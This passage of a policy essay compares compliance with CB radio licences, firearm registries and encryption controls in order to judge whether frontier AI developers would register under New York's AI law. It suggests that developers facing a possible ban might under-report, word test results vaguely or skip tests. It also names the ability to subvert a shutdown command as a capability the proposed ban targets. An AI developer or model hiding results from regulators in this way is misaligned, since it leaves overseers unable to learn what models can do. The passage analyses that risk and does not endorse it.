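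The Justice Department had largely given up on the CB rules before the boom peaked. A memo of February 1974, summarised in the Office of Legal Counsel's *FCC enforcement relating to citizen band radios* (1974), called them "virtually unenforceable". Radios were easy to buy, and violations were common and hard to detect. Prosecutors and judges also regarded the violations as harmless, so anyone caught would probably go unpunished.

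GAO's audit the following year explained why detection was hard. The FCC had planned thirteen travelling enforcement teams but could afford only four. Engineers drove around a city for several evenings with direction-finding equipment, and finding a single violator could take an hour. Operators were supposed to give their call signs, but many used names like "Silver Fox" and "Bootlegger" instead. Failure to identify the station was the most common violation the FCC cited in fiscal 1974, at 2,398 of about 9,600 cases.

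The penalties were tiny relative to the number of licensees. In fiscal 1974 the FCC imposed 1,159 fines on CB operators, totalling $264,000. About 1.1 million licences were in force at the end of the calendar year, so that was roughly one fine per thousand licensees and an expected cost of 24 cents each. Many of those fined never paid, and the FCC collected only $55,011, or about five cents per licensee. *The Role of Field Operations in the Federal Communications Commission's Regulatory Structure* (Eschwege, 1978), a later GAO review, reports that field staff were imposing just over 1,400 CB fines a year by fiscal 1977. There were more than five million licences by then, so the rate had fallen to about one fine per 3,600 licensees.

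Until February 1978 the FCC could fine only licence holders. It could send an unlicensed operator a warning letter or ask a federal prosecutor to bring a criminal case, but most prosecutors were reluctant to do so. In 1973 and 1974 it referred 79 CB cases for prosecution. GAO pointed out that a licensed user was therefore much more likely to be penalised than an unlicensed one who committed the same offence. Such offences included chatting about the weather, which the rules prohibited until 1975. In the decision rule, F was close to zero for people who did not register, and registering added a small L.

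Ignorance of the rules also contributed to violations. The Government Printing Office charged $5.35 for a copy of the CB rules, more than the licence cost after the fee cut. Joseph Casey, head of the FCC's investigations branch, said in The Christian Science Monitor's *CB radio* that many violators were not bad people and had bought a radio, plugged it in and copied what they heard.

### How many had no licence?

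GAO found no reliable count of unlicensed operators. The FCC estimated that about a third of serious violators had no licence, while others estimated that 50 to 80% of all violators were unlicensed. When the FCC inspected trucks fitted with CB sets, nearly 57% of the operators were unlicensed.

These figures describe different groups, so they conflict less than they seem to. A third of serious violators could be unlicensed even if half of all violators were. Truckers were a special case, since they used CB to avoid the police and had strong reason not to send their names and addresses to the federal government. None of the figures gives the proportion of all CB users who were unlicensed, and the estimates based on violators would overstate it if unlicensed users broke the other rules more often.

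The Christian Science Monitor's figures for 1979, generally regarded as the peak year, are consistent with nearly full compliance and with compliance below 50%. There were about 14 million licensees and between 20 and 30 million radios. Dividing licensees by radios gives 47 to 70%, but this is not a reliable compliance rate because one licence could cover several radios. In 1975 the FCC had authorised almost 6 million transmitters under 1.5 million licences, or about four each. If the average licensee in 1979 owned only one and a half radios, licensed users would account for 21 million of them, which is more than the lower estimate of the total. If there were 30 million radios and each licensee owned one, more than half of the radios belonged to people without a licence.

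What the inspectors found in trucks makes full compliance hard to believe, but 14 million licences is an impressive number for a rule the government could not enforce. Most licence holders must have known, or could easily have learned, that nobody was going to check.

### The end of CB licensing

The White House considered abolishing the CB licence in 1976. Officials expected manufacturers and users to welcome the idea, but the memos filed with Keller (1976), *White House Meeting on CB Radio*, record that every manufacturer and user at the meeting opposed it. They thought a licence reminded people that they were responsible for how they used their sets, and some suggested issuing it in the shop, as with firearms. The Council of Economic Advisers thought licensing had no value for law enforcement, but the White House dropped the proposal to abolish it. The people at the meeting came from the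 industry and organised clubs, and were hardly typical of the motorists who had bought sets because a song had made CB popular.

Enforcement improved somewhat. A 1976 FCC study found that visits by its special CB units increased compliance with the operating rules and that more frequent visits would increase it further. But GAO had already criticised the way the agency measured these effects, because it often took the "after" readings on Sunday evenings, when people used CB differently. The units were also thinly spread. The one in Georgia had eight employees for seven states and aimed to visit one place a month. From 1978 the FCC could fine unlicensed operators up to $2,000 per violation. No figures show whether the threat of fines persuaded anyone to get a licence, and CB's popularity was about to fall.

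By 1983 the number of licensees had fallen to between 5 and 8 million. Violations had declined with the number of casual users, and budget cuts had led the FCC to disband its special units. The FCC then abolished the individual licence, saying it was worth little compared with the cost of administering it. This saved just over $360,000 a year. The technical rules stayed in force, and manufacturers had to include a copy with every radio.

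### Illegal sets in Britain

Britain had no legal CB service until 1981, so users had no way to comply. They used imported AM sets on the American frequencies. Officials heard about 8,800 illicit stations during their ordinary work in the first quarter of 1980, according to Hansard (1980), the parliamentary record. A minister told the Commons that the authorities prosecuted 331 people in the first nine months of that year, of whom 325 were convicted (Hansard, 1980).

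Use continued to grow. In March 1981, *CB on storm wave*, in the trade paper Commercial Motor, gave an estimate of 300,000 illegal sets. The government based its own estimates on monitored transmissions (Hansard, 1981), so they would have missed any set that was silent when an official was listening. In July the Home Secretary, William Whitelaw, declined to give a number but conceded that illicit use was significantly higher than the figure he had supplied in May (Hansard, 1981).

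A legal CB service opened on 2 November 1981. Post offices sold an annual licence for £10, which covered up to three sets, as Hansard's *Citizens Band Radio* (1981) records. But the government had chosen FM, which caused less interference, and the existing AM sets remained illegal. Because their owners could not register them, they would have to buy new equipment as well as a licence, so complying cost far more than £10.

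About 350,000 people took out licences in the first year, according to Hansard (1983). Many were probably newcomers who had waited for CB to become legal, so the total doesn't show that most illegal users came forward, even though it is close to Commercial Motor's estimate of their number. Many AM users carried on. The government reported in Hansard (1981) that British Telecom's interference service was still tracing them in December 1981, as far as its staffing allowed, and that customs officers were seizing large numbers of imported sets.

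Only 36% of the licences issued in the first month had been renewed by mid-January 1983. Some holders may have been late, because those licences had expired only in November or December. But people who bought a licence in the first month were presumably among the keenest or most law-abiding, so the low renewal rate is surprising. Those who didn't renew may have lost interest in CB, or they may have found that nothing happened to people who didn't pay. The risk of prosecution was low. In 1982 there were about 2,350 prosecutions nationwide for illegal AM transmissions but only 24 involving FM. Of those 24, 13 were against licence holders who had broken the licence's terms, and only 11 were for using a legal type of set without a licence.

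Those numbers suggest that the authorities were mainly enforcing the ban on AM transmissions, which interfered with television and the emergency services, and that the licence was secondary. Britain abolished the licence on 8 December 2006, according to *Citizens Band radio*, by the communications regulator Ofcom. One respondent to Ofcom's consultation guessed that only about 20,000 users were left.

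### Why amateurs registered

A low chance of detection partly explains the failure of CB licensing. Unlicensed CB users could hide among millions of others, often in moving vehicles, while an amateur without a call sign stood out at once. But detection cannot explain why so many CB users did get licences. The chance of a penalty was negligible for all of them, and before 1978 it was lower for unlicensed users than for licensed ones. Most of the 14 million licensees in 1979 must have applied because it was the law, or because it was cheap and easy and the shop or a friend told them to. This fits Tyler's view that the threat of punishment explains only a small part of why people obey the law.

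Cheap equipment mattered mainly because it increased the number of users. A glut of old models in 1978 cut the price of some sets from $80 or more to as little as $30, and both licences and violations were plentiful the following year. The FCC's enforcement staff did not grow with the number of radios, so each new user reduced the chance of detection for everyone else. There is no sign that people with cheap sets were less honest, but casual buyers were probably less willing to wait months for a licence for a $30 radio.

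The small benefit of a CB licence looks more important. Nobody on the CB channels cared whether other users had one, and a licence gave its holder no protection from them. GAO surveyed business users whose licences were about to expire and got 339 usable replies. Of those who answered the question about renewal, 31% did not intend to renew, and 80% of those giving reasons for not renewing cited congestion from hobby chatter. Other people's violations had spoiled the service that lawful users were paying for. Amateur operators, by contrast, checked whether others were licensed, so people needed a licence to join their community.

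It is difficult to separate this from self-selection. People who learn Morse code to join a hobby are likely to be more committed to it and more careful about its rules than people who just buy a radio. They also have more to lose, since the FCC can take away a licence they studied for months to earn. And once CB existed, people who wanted to talk on the radio without taking an examination could use that instead, which must have kept some potential evaders off the amateur bands. Because the two populations differ, comparing them cannot show that an examination and a call sign they valued would have made CB users behave like hams. Most would probably have bought a radio anyway and skipped the examination.

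The FCC's ability to detect violations seems to have limited what it could enforce, while the value of a licence and the trouble of getting one determined how many people complied within those limits. British users faced a real threat of prosecution for using AM, which spread anyway, and a negligible threat for using FM without a licence.

### How visible is a frontier training run?

The few well-known AI developers that New York covers resemble amateurs more than CB users. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified just over thirty publicly announced models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Several companies had produced more than one, so there were fewer developers than models, and fewer still had reached New York's threshold of 10^26. Even if the number has grown severalfold since, one official could keep track of them, whereas the FCC's Georgia unit had eight people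 for the CB users of seven states.

A training run of 10^26 operations also requires a lot of equipment. The cluster in the earlier example had 30,000 chips and needed about 96 days. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking, the cluster uses 42 megawatts, about as much as 35,000 American homes. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the run would cost about $139 million. Somebody has to sell the chips, connect the building to the grid and hire engineers who can keep the cluster running, and investors and lenders will want to know what they are paying for.

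Outsiders can find the largest AI computing sites from satellite images, building permits and company announcements, but a complete list is much harder to make, even for specialists. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues compiled a dataset of 500 AI computing clusters from such public evidence. The largest in March 2025, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, had 200,000 chips and needed about 300 megawatts. They estimated that their dataset covered only 10 to 20% of the world's total AI cluster performance.

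A building full of chips also reveals little about what its owner is doing with them. The same cluster can train a new model one month and answer customers' questions the next. A large company could train a model above the threshold at a well-known site without any outsider noticing. The FCC had the opposite problem with CB, because anyone could hear what an operator was saying but locating him took an hour.

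Releasing a model usually reveals it, just as transmitting revealed a radio. Customers try it, researchers estimate its size, and rivals notice. If a developer uses a model only inside the company, employees know about it, and the firm that rents out the computers may too, but officials will normally learn of it only if somebody tells them. The chance of detection therefore depends on what developers must declare. It is close to one for New York's list of companies. For a rule that requires a notice for each model, such as the EU's, it is high for models on sale and could be quite low for those used only in-house.

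Training runs that reach a given level of ability will also become less visible. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimates from results between 2012 and 2023 that better methods halved the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. The table applies that rate to the 96-day run above, keeping the chips and the rental price the same.

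| Time since the first run | Operations needed | Chips for a 96-day run | Power | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 30,000 | 42 megawatts | $139 million |
| Two years | 1.25 × 10^25 | 3,750 | 5 megawatts | $17 million |
| Four years | 1.6 × 10^24 | 470 | 0.7 megawatts | $2.2 million |

After four years, a training run that once needed its own power supply would fit in a small part of an ordinary data centre, and hundreds of companies and universities could afford it. The rate is uncertain. Ho and colleagues put the halving time at 5 to 14 months, so the run could need anywhere between about 40 and 2,800 chips after four years. They measured how well models predict text, which is an imperfect guide to what a model can do. Better chips would reduce the number needed further.

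The most advanced models of the day will still need enormous clusters, because developers have generally used the savings for more ambitious training runs. A register of those models can therefore remain as manageable as the amateur service. But the abilities that were at the frontier four years earlier will spread to people unknown to officials, as two-way radio did when the price of a set fell to $30. If legislators lower the threshold to keep those abilities on the register, they will have to find hundreds or thousands of small developers, many of them with little to gain from registering.

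## Fear of confiscation: firearm registries

CB users ignored the licence mostly because nobody checked for it and it was worth little to them. Few of them probably worried that the FCC would use its files to confiscate their radios. Gun owners do worry that a registry will be used to confiscate their guns, and the Canadian government has banned guns that their owners had registered. This fear is the qL term in the decision rule, and it is likely to be largest when the registry accompanies a ban.

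Several American states have combined a registry with a ban on selling "assault weapons", which are mostly semi-automatic rifles (they reload themselves but fire once per pull of the trigger) with detachable magazines and military-style features such as a pistol grip. Anyone who already owned one could keep it by registering it before a deadline, which meant telling the police about a weapon that the legislature had just banned others from buying.

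New York passed such a law, the SAFE Act, in January 2013, a month after a gunman killed 26 people at a school in Newtown, Connecticut. When the registration deadline arrived in April 2014, The Christian Science Monitor's *New York gun owners shrug off tough new rules* reported that many owners saw the registry as preparation for a complete ban. Some shredded their forms in public. A gun-control campaigner replied, "If you register it, you can keep it." The law did allow this, but the owners were worried that a later one would not.

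Owners who didn't register were unlikely to be arrested. Smith (2019), in *Massive noncompliance with SAFE Act*, reports only 11 arrests for failing to register an otherwise legal assault weapon in roughly the law's first three and a half years. That is one arrest for every 87,000 unregistered guns if New York had a million such weapons, as the gun industry estimates, or one for every 5,000 if it had only 100,000. If an owner assumes the higher risk and thinks an arrest would cost her $20,000, including the lawyer and the loss of the rifle, her expected penalty for not registering is $4. If the rifle is worth $1,000, her expected loss from registering is larger than that whenever she thinks the chance of confiscation is above 0.4%.

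Registering the rifle lets its owner take it to a shooting range without worrying who sees it. That might well be worth more than $4 to someone who shoots every weekend, but it is worth almost nothing to someone who keeps the rifle in a cupboard.

### Counts from New York, Connecticut and California

New York's register held 44,485 weapons belonging to 23,847 people, according to The Trace, a news site that covers guns. The estimate of one million comes from the National Shooting Sports Foundation, the gun industry's trade association. The Trace reports it as the largest likely number of New Yorkers who own these weapons, while Smith reports it as the number of weapons. The compliance rate is 2.4% of owners on the first reading and 4.4% of weapons on the second.

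In Connecticut, owners registered more than 50,000 weapons under a similar law passed in 2013. A Hartford Courant columnist, citing industry analysts, estimated that up to 350,000 remained unregistered. The Christian Science Monitor put the number of owners who refused at 300,000, but it also quoted the Courant's Dan Haar as saying the state had probably created "tens of thousands" of new criminals, which suggests that far fewer owners refused.

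California's first attempt at registration went worst. When a year-long window closed in 1990, owners had registered about 7,000 of an estimated 300,000 guns. The register has since grown to 145,253, partly because the state extended the law to more weapons, and the estimated total has grown to a million.

| Register | Guns registered | Estimated total | Source of the estimate | Implied compliance |
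|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2013 act | 44,485 | 1,000,000 | Industry association | 4.4% |
| Connecticut, 2013 act | 50,000 | 400,000 (including those registered) | Industry analysts, upper figure | 12.5% |
| California, 1990 | 7,000 | 300,000 | Not stated | 2.3% |
| California, later total | 145,253 | 1,000,000 | Not stated | 14.5% |

The gun industry has an interest in high estimates of how many weapons the laws cover, because they make the laws look futile and its products popular. Some owners also removed the pistol grip or another listed feature, so they no longer had to register the weapon. But the conclusion holds for New York even if the trade association exaggerated tenfold, since fewer than half of the weapons would still be registered. It is less certain for Connecticut, where compliance would be a third if 100,000 weapons were unregistered instead of 350,000.

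### Reworking the Illinois figure

Illinois banned the sale of assault weapons in January 2023 and gave existing owners until 1 January 2024 to register. WBEZ, a Chicago public radio station, reported that just over 29,000 people had registered by the deadline, or 1.2% of the 2.4 million who hold the state's firearm owner's card. McLean County had the highest rate, at 1.8%.

Those percentages greatly understate compliance, because most cardholders own nothing the law requires them to register. A better denominator is the number who own a banned weapon, which nobody knows. WBEZ cites a 2022 Washington Post-Ipsos poll in which 20% of American gun owners said they owned an AR-15, the country's bestselling rifle and one that Illinois banned. If 20% of McLean County's cardholders own one, about 9% of the people affected had registered. The same calculation gives 6% for the whole state.

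The calculation assumes that Illinois cardholders own AR-15s at the national rate. Some cardholders have no gun, and Cook County, which includes Chicago, banned these rifles in 2013, so the true rate may be lower and compliance higher. But the state law also covers many other weapons, and certain accessories and ammunition, which would make the affected group larger. The poll also depends on people telling a stranger what guns they own.

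The result is very sensitive to that 20%:

| Share of cardholders who own a banned weapon | People affected | Compliance, whole state | Compliance, McLean County |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 120,000 | 24% | 36% |
| 10% | 240,000 | 12% | 18% |
| 20% | 480,000 | 6% | 9% |
| 30% | 720,000 | 4% | 6% |

WBEZ also reports that gun advocates and experts put the number of affected cardholders in the "tens of thousands", far below the 480,000 estimated from the poll. Another 6,200 people registered in January 2024, after the deadline. If only 100,000 people owned a banned weapon, compliance would be 35% with those late registrations included. The poll seems the better guide, since it is based on what people said they owned. Its 6% is a rough estimate and could be several times too low, but none of these figures is evidence that most owners complied.

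### Canada's long-gun registry

Canada tried to register every gun, including ordinary hunting rifles and shotguns, and most owners could expect to keep theirs. The Firearms Act of 1995 required all owners to have a licence by 2001 and to register each gun by 2003. The Department of Justice expected to spend C$119 million and recover C$117 million of it in fees, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Costs of Implementing the Canadian Firearms Program* (2002). The office's *Canadian Firearms Program* (2006) puts the net cost by March 2005 at C$946 million.

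This amount covers the licensing of owners as well as the registration of guns, though people often call it the cost of the gun registry. By the end, licensing was the more expensive part. In the 2005–06 budget, C$61.5 million went to licensing and C$15.7 million to registration, according to *Hubris in the North* (Mauser, 2007), a critical study for the Fraser Institute, a free-market think tank.

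Much of the overrun came from paperwork. The department had predicted that 20% of licence applications and 40% of registrations would contain errors or omissions, but the actual figure was about 90%, and staff had to contact far more owners than planned. It had budgeted C$4.60 to process each registration and soon raised that to C$16.28 for an owner's first gun. Officials later admitted that the form required more information than they needed and that unclear questions discouraged people from complying.

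Provincial opposition added to the cost. Alberta challenged the act in court with the support of five other provinces and two territories, and lost in the Supreme Court in 2000. Alberta, British Columbia, Manitoba, Newfoundland and Labrador, and Saskatchewan used their right not to administer the scheme, so the federal government had to run it there.

By 1999 owners had registered less than 3% of the seven million guns the department thought existed. The department then simplified the form, advertised, accepted applications online and reduced or waived fees. By November 2004 the register listed nearly seven million guns. Owners' suspicion of the government is unlikely to have faded in those five years, so effort, cost and delay must explain much of the low early figure.

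A witness who spoke for gun owners at a parliamentary hearing said the register eventually listed 7,493,033 guns belonging to 1,835,319 people, according to testimony published by openparliament.ca. He argued that the register was only half complete, because he estimated that Canadians owned 13.8 million guns. The government's estimate started at seven million, fell to 5.9 million in 2000 and was 7.9 million in 2001.

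| Estimate of all guns in Canada | Source | Share on the register at 7.49 million |
|---|---|---|
| 5.9 million | Department of Justice, 2000 | 127% |
| 7.9 million | Department of Justice, 2001 | 95% |
| 12 to 15 million | Mauser | 50 to 62% |
| 13.8 million | Gun owners' witness | 54% |
| 25 million | Highest estimate cited by Mauser | 30% |

The 127% figure shows that the estimate made in 2000, when the department was explaining why so few people had applied, was too low. The government's surveys probably missed owners who did not intend to register. The witness started from an official 1976 count, based on imports and domestic production, and may have subtracted too few guns lost or destroyed since then. The true rate probably lay between the two sides' figures.

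Participation was much lower among Indigenous Canadians. Mauser cites an estimate that fewer than a quarter of people in First Nation communities had complied, and one band in British Columbia issued its own licences. A court injunction halted registration in the territory of Nunavut. Some Indigenous groups argued that treaties protected their right to hunt, so they objected more to federal authority than to the risk of losing a particular gun.

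Mauser thought an incomplete register was worse than useless to the police, because an officer who found no entry for a house might wrongly assume it had no gun. He also expected violent criminals to be the least likely to register. The Canadian Association of Chiefs of Police replied that officers could still learn from an entry that a gun was there, and that when a court ordered someone to give up their weapons, police knew at least some of what to look for.

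If a quarter of homes contain a gun and half of those homes are on the register, an entry makes it nearly certain that a home has a gun. The lack of an entry lowers the chance only from 25% to about 14%, and by less if the resident is the kind of person who would not register. Police can therefore act on the entries in a partial register, but they cannot safely assume that an unlisted home has no gun.

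Parliament abolished the long-gun registry in 2012 and ordered its records destroyed. Quebec sued to keep the data on its own residents and lost in the Supreme Court in 2015. Owners still had to hold a licence and register handguns and other "restricted" weapons, which then included the AR-15.

### The 2026 compensation programme

In May 2020 the federal cabinet banned about 1,500 models and variants of what it called assault-style firearms, including the AR-15, and has since expanded the list to more than 2,500. The police knew who owned the registered AR-15s because those owners had followed the rules for years. Many of the other banned guns, such as the Ruger Mini-14 rifle, had been on the long-gun registry, whose records no longer existed. An owner who had refused to register an AR-15 could have kept it illegally more easily than one who had complied.

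The gun owners' witness described earlier examples to Parliament, saying that the 1995 act had put 585,000 registered firearms on the prohibited list, and that the police had later added two more types and demanded that owners surrender them. Canadian owners therefore have some evidence for giving q a substantial value.

The government offered to pay owners for the newly banned guns. Between 19 January and 31 March 2026, 37,869 people declared more than 67,000 firearms, according to the Government of Canada's *Declaration period for the Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program closing* (2026). That was about half of the 136,000 the government had budgeted for. In *WITHDRAW from the ASFCP* (2026), written for the Canadian Coalition for Firearm Rights, Wilson complained that officials kept changing this target, and put the number of affected guns at more than two million. By her estimate,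 owners had declared about 3% of them. The 41% in Blacklock's Reporter's *Find 41% Of Banned Firearms* (2026) must rest on a total close to the government's.

These percentages are not compliance rates for registration, because people who declared a gun under this programme were applying to be paid for giving it up, whereas people who register a gun expect to keep it. Declaring was voluntary, and owners who did not declare had until 30 October 2026 to comply with the law by handing the gun to the police without payment, exporting it or having it permanently deactivated. The low number of declarations in March therefore did not mean that anybody had yet broken the law.

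Many owners also had a good reason to wait. The Supreme Court agreed in March to hear the coalition's challenge to the ban, and an owner whose gun the police had already destroyed would gain little from a victory. The government then extended the amnesty until 90 days after the court's decision, as the Government of Canada's *Firearms compensation program for businesses closes* (2026) explains. The court heard the case on 9 and 10 November, and Bronskill (2026), in *Legal battle over federal firearms ban heads to Supreme Court of Canada*, reported that it should rule by the end of 2027. Owners who held out may get no money if the ban survives, because the declaration period is over. A minister said in late October that the programme was nearing its end, according to Dhaliwal (2026), in *Will Ottawa force gun owners to surrender firearms without pay?*

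Gun businesses claimed compensation for more than 61,900 firearms in a second round that closed in June, on top of about 12,000 that the authorities had already collected and destroyed. No reliable total exists to show what share of their stock this was, but businesses had reason to comply because they have little use for guns they cannot sell and their invoices show what they bought.

### Why so few owners registered

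Ignorance of the law cannot explain much of the low number of registrations in New York. The law was in the news for months, and it would be odd if most owners of such rifles had missed the argument about them. Paloma Capanna, the lawyer who sued to obtain the state's registration totals, called the low number "a massive act of civil disobedience", but she was not neutral, and no one can infer owners' motives from a total.

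Confusion is a more plausible explanation in Illinois. In mid-January 2024, two weeks after the registration deadline, the state police adopted final rules on which weapons and accessories owners had to register. Registrations that month increased the number of registrants by about a fifth, so some people had been late or unsure rather than defiant. Others feared that filing late would incriminate them. The police said the law set no penalty for lateness, but a county could treat a late registration as invalid.

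Some owners and officials believed that the laws were void. The sheriff of White County, Illinois, said that he and most other residents thought the ban violated the constitutional right to bear arms. If owners were only waiting for a ruling, registrations should have risen after courts upheld the laws. A federal judge upheld most of New York's act in December 2013, almost four months before the deadline, yet very few owners registered. Appeals were still possible, so some owners may still have been waiting, but many evidently trusted their own reading of the Constitution over the judge's.

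Sheriffs made it easier to act on that belief. In Illinois, which has 102 counties, more than 80 sheriffs said they would not enforce or comply with the law. In New York, 52 of 62 counties passed resolutions against the SAFE Act. Yet registration rates in Illinois counties did not closely match the sheriffs' positions. Only 23 people registered in White County, or 0.5% of cardholders. In Kendall County, whose sheriff also criticised the law, the rate was 1.7%, one of the highest in the state. Cook County's sheriff promised to enforce the law, but fewer than 1% of cardholders there registered, probably because of the county's earlier ban. His office admitted that it could find an unregistered gun only by searching a home or car on suspicion of a crime.

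Saskatchewan and Alberta back the challenge to Canada's federal ban on assault-style firearms, and Saskatchewan's firearms commissioner has told owners that provincial legislation protects them. The Government of Canada's *Number of assault-style firearms declared by province and territory* (2026) lists 1,255 declarations from Saskatchewan, 7,334 from Alberta and 27,487 from Ontario, or roughly 100, 150 and 170 per 100,000 people. But Ontario also supports the challengers (Otis, 2026, *Opponents of assault-style firearm ban reach 'end of the line'*), and Quebec's rate was about 110. Provincial politics may have discouraged some owners from declaring their guns, but the differences could also reflect who owned these guns before the ban.

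Organised refusal is hard to measure, even when it is public. Wilson's coalition told owners who had declared their guns how to withdraw, and urged them to do so because "reducing the already failing numbers for this gun grab is essential". When she wrote this on 27 March, owners had declared 51,000 guns. Four days later the total was above 67,000. Some owners may have withdrawn, but many more declared guns as the deadline approached, since missing it meant losing any chance of payment.

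A low chance of detection only partly explains why people refused to register. American CB radio users also ran almost no risk of being caught without a licence, yet 14 million of them held one in 1979. The obvious difference is what people thought the government might do with the list. The UCLA law professor Adam Winkler told WBEZ that registering these guns was "like asking people to register if they smoke pot". Some owners might register for legal protection, but others would see no reason to volunteer the information when they were unlikely to be caught.

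In 1991, before it had a general registry, Canada restricted military-style semi-automatic rifles. Mauser cites a police estimate that owners registered about 12% of those imported. Under the later general registry, owners registered around half of all guns, even by the critics' estimates. Distrust of the government affected both registers, but owners of military-style rifles had more reason to expect a ban, which eventually came. This comparison is suggestive at best, because the general registry also had years of advertising and simpler forms.

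Fear of confiscation probably explains a good part of the difference in compliance between registers, but a general register with little threat of a ban can also fail. One of Mauser's own foreign examples is West Germany, which began a general register in 1972, when the government thought there were 17 to 20 million guns in the country. Owners registered only 3.2 million, or 16 to 19%, which is close to the rates for registers tied to a ban.

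The fear is also hard to separate from broader distrust. The witness who addressed Canada's Parliament cited a Canadian Shooting Sports Association survey of 2,018 gun owners, 74% of whom said they had not trusted the police since the Firearms Act. The association was campaigning against the registry, so the figure may be inflated. But a government will struggle to convince people who distrust it that it has no plans to use the registry to confiscate their guns.

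### Would filing expose an AI developer to a ban?

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would ban some of what AI developers are now building. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. A system also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

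*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes a bill that would create a federal agency to monitor frontier systems throughout their existence and oversee the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Development of advanced systems would pause until the agency had set its rules. After that, developers would need federal approval before deploying an advanced system, which would make this a licensing law. People who tried to evade the ban could face 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

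The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders argues that the bill holds companies to their own promises, because Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each said they would stop or delay development if their safeguards fell behind. Some employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the bill. Critics think it would ban much more than its name suggests. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban.

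Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and it will lapse when that Congress ends in January. But q also includes the chance that any later legislature passes such a law, and a developer planning several years ahead could not put that chance at zero. Canada, for example, banned the AR-15 decades after it began registering the rifle.

Even a likely ban would give a large developer little reason to avoid New York's register. The decision rule depends on how much registering adds to the risk of confiscation. Suppose a gun owner sees a 5% chance of a ban, and the police would find every registered rifle but only 2% of the others. Registering raises his chance of losing the rifle from 0.1% to 5%. Now suppose a well-known AI company sees the same 5% chance of a ban. Federal officials would be certain to find it if it had registered, and would have a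 99.9% chance of finding it if it had not, because it advertises its products. Registering raises its risk only from 4.995% to 5%.

New York's disclosure statement, which need not name any models, would do little to help anyone enforce a ban. The government would already know that a large developer filing one builds AI. Such a developer is more like a Canadian gun shop than a rifle owner in White County, because it has customers, suppliers and invoices and cannot operate in secret.

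The calculation changes for a model that the company uses only internally. If officials would have a 30% chance of discovering such a model on their own, reporting it accounts for 70% of the risk that a ban would catch it. Reporting what a model can do also adds to the risk. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the ability to subvert a shutdown command is one of the dangerous capabilities that the agency would require to be removed. A developer that reported such behaviour to New York as a safety incident, or described it in a quarterly risk assessment, would supply evidence that its model needed to be altered or destroyed.

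Developers are therefore more likely to register and then disclose as little as possible than to refuse to register. They might describe test results vaguely, or avoid running a test whose result they would have to report. This would be much harder to detect than a missing name on a short list. It would also matter more, because officials already know who the large developers are but need their help to learn what the models can do.

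Leaks are a separate danger. Shortly before New York passed the SAFE Act, a newspaper in White Plains caused an outcry by publishing the addresses of local pistol permit holders. The act therefore barred officials from releasing registration forms, and a court allowed registration totals to be published only after two years of litigation. New York's AI law also exempts some of what developers file from freedom of information requests, but the exemption doesn't protect those filings from hackers or careless employees.

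### Limits on how officials may use a register

In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the US Supreme Court held that the government could not punish a man for failing to register a weapon if registering it would have meant confessing to a crime. Congress responded by barring prosecutors from using what a person files as evidence of an offence committed before or at the time of filing, and the court upheld the revised law in 1971. Corporations have no constitutional privilege against self-incrimination, so an AI company could not rely on *Haynes*. A legislature could give companies similar protection by statute, for example by barring penalties based on a prompt and honest incident report.

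Trade secrets have stronger protection. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government might have to compensate a pesticide maker for disclosing its test data, or using it to help a competitor, if the company had submitted the data while the law promised to keep it confidential. An AI law that explicitly promised confidentiality could thus give developers a claim to compensation that survived a change in the law. The promise would not stop a later government from banning the model.

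A government can break a promise not to use a register for confiscation more easily than it can recover deleted records. Canada destroyed its long-gun records, so the government that later banned the Mini-14 could not consult them. Rules for a register of AI models could require technical details to be erased by a fixed date, perhaps two years after a developer withdraws a model from use. Canada's compensation programme used a weaker form of this idea, in which owners could withdraw their declaration and their consent to the use of their information until the authorities collected the gun.

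Lawmakers could also forbid officials to pass filings to an agency that enforces a ban, but they could repeal that rule in the same bill that created the ban. The rule could also defeat one purpose of the register, informing later laws. A narrower rule, which might be easier to defend, would let officials use the filings to decide what the law should be but require independent evidence to prosecute a company for what it had reported. This would not help a developer whose main fear is the new law itself.

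## Permission to publish: encryption export controls

Unlike most gun owners who refused to register, who did so quietly, opponents of American encryption controls broke or challenged the rules in public, often under their own names, and three of them sued the government. They also faced a stricter rule than gun owners did, because officials could refuse them permission to put a program on the internet. By 2000 the government had given up much of that power, and programmers could lawfully post encryption code on a website if they told officials where to find it.

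### How software became a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the twentieth century its main users were soldiers, diplomats and spies, and the United States controlled exports of cipher machines along with other military equipment. The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 let the president draw up a Munitions List of items that nobody could export without a licence. The State Department ran the list, which had separate categories for tanks, body armour, and cryptographic systems and software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality", as quoted in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996).

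By the 1990s those words also described programs that ran on a home computer. Americans could use any encryption they liked inside the country, but officials treated posting a program online as exporting it, because foreigners could download it. Rules issued in 1996 made this explicit. The government's main concern was protecting its own intelligence gathering. A State Department official, quoted in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), said that the spread of encryption would make it easier for foreign targets to keep information from American intelligence.

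Anyone who published a listed program without a licence risked seizure and prosecution, according to an *amicus brief* that the privacy group EPIC filed in support of one challenger. The maximum penalty was ten years in prison and a $1 million fine. Businesses that made or exported listed items also had to register with the State Department. Cindy Cohn, a lawyer for another challenger, protested that the rules required her client, a mathematician, to register as an arms dealer to publish his ideas.

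### PGP and the printed book

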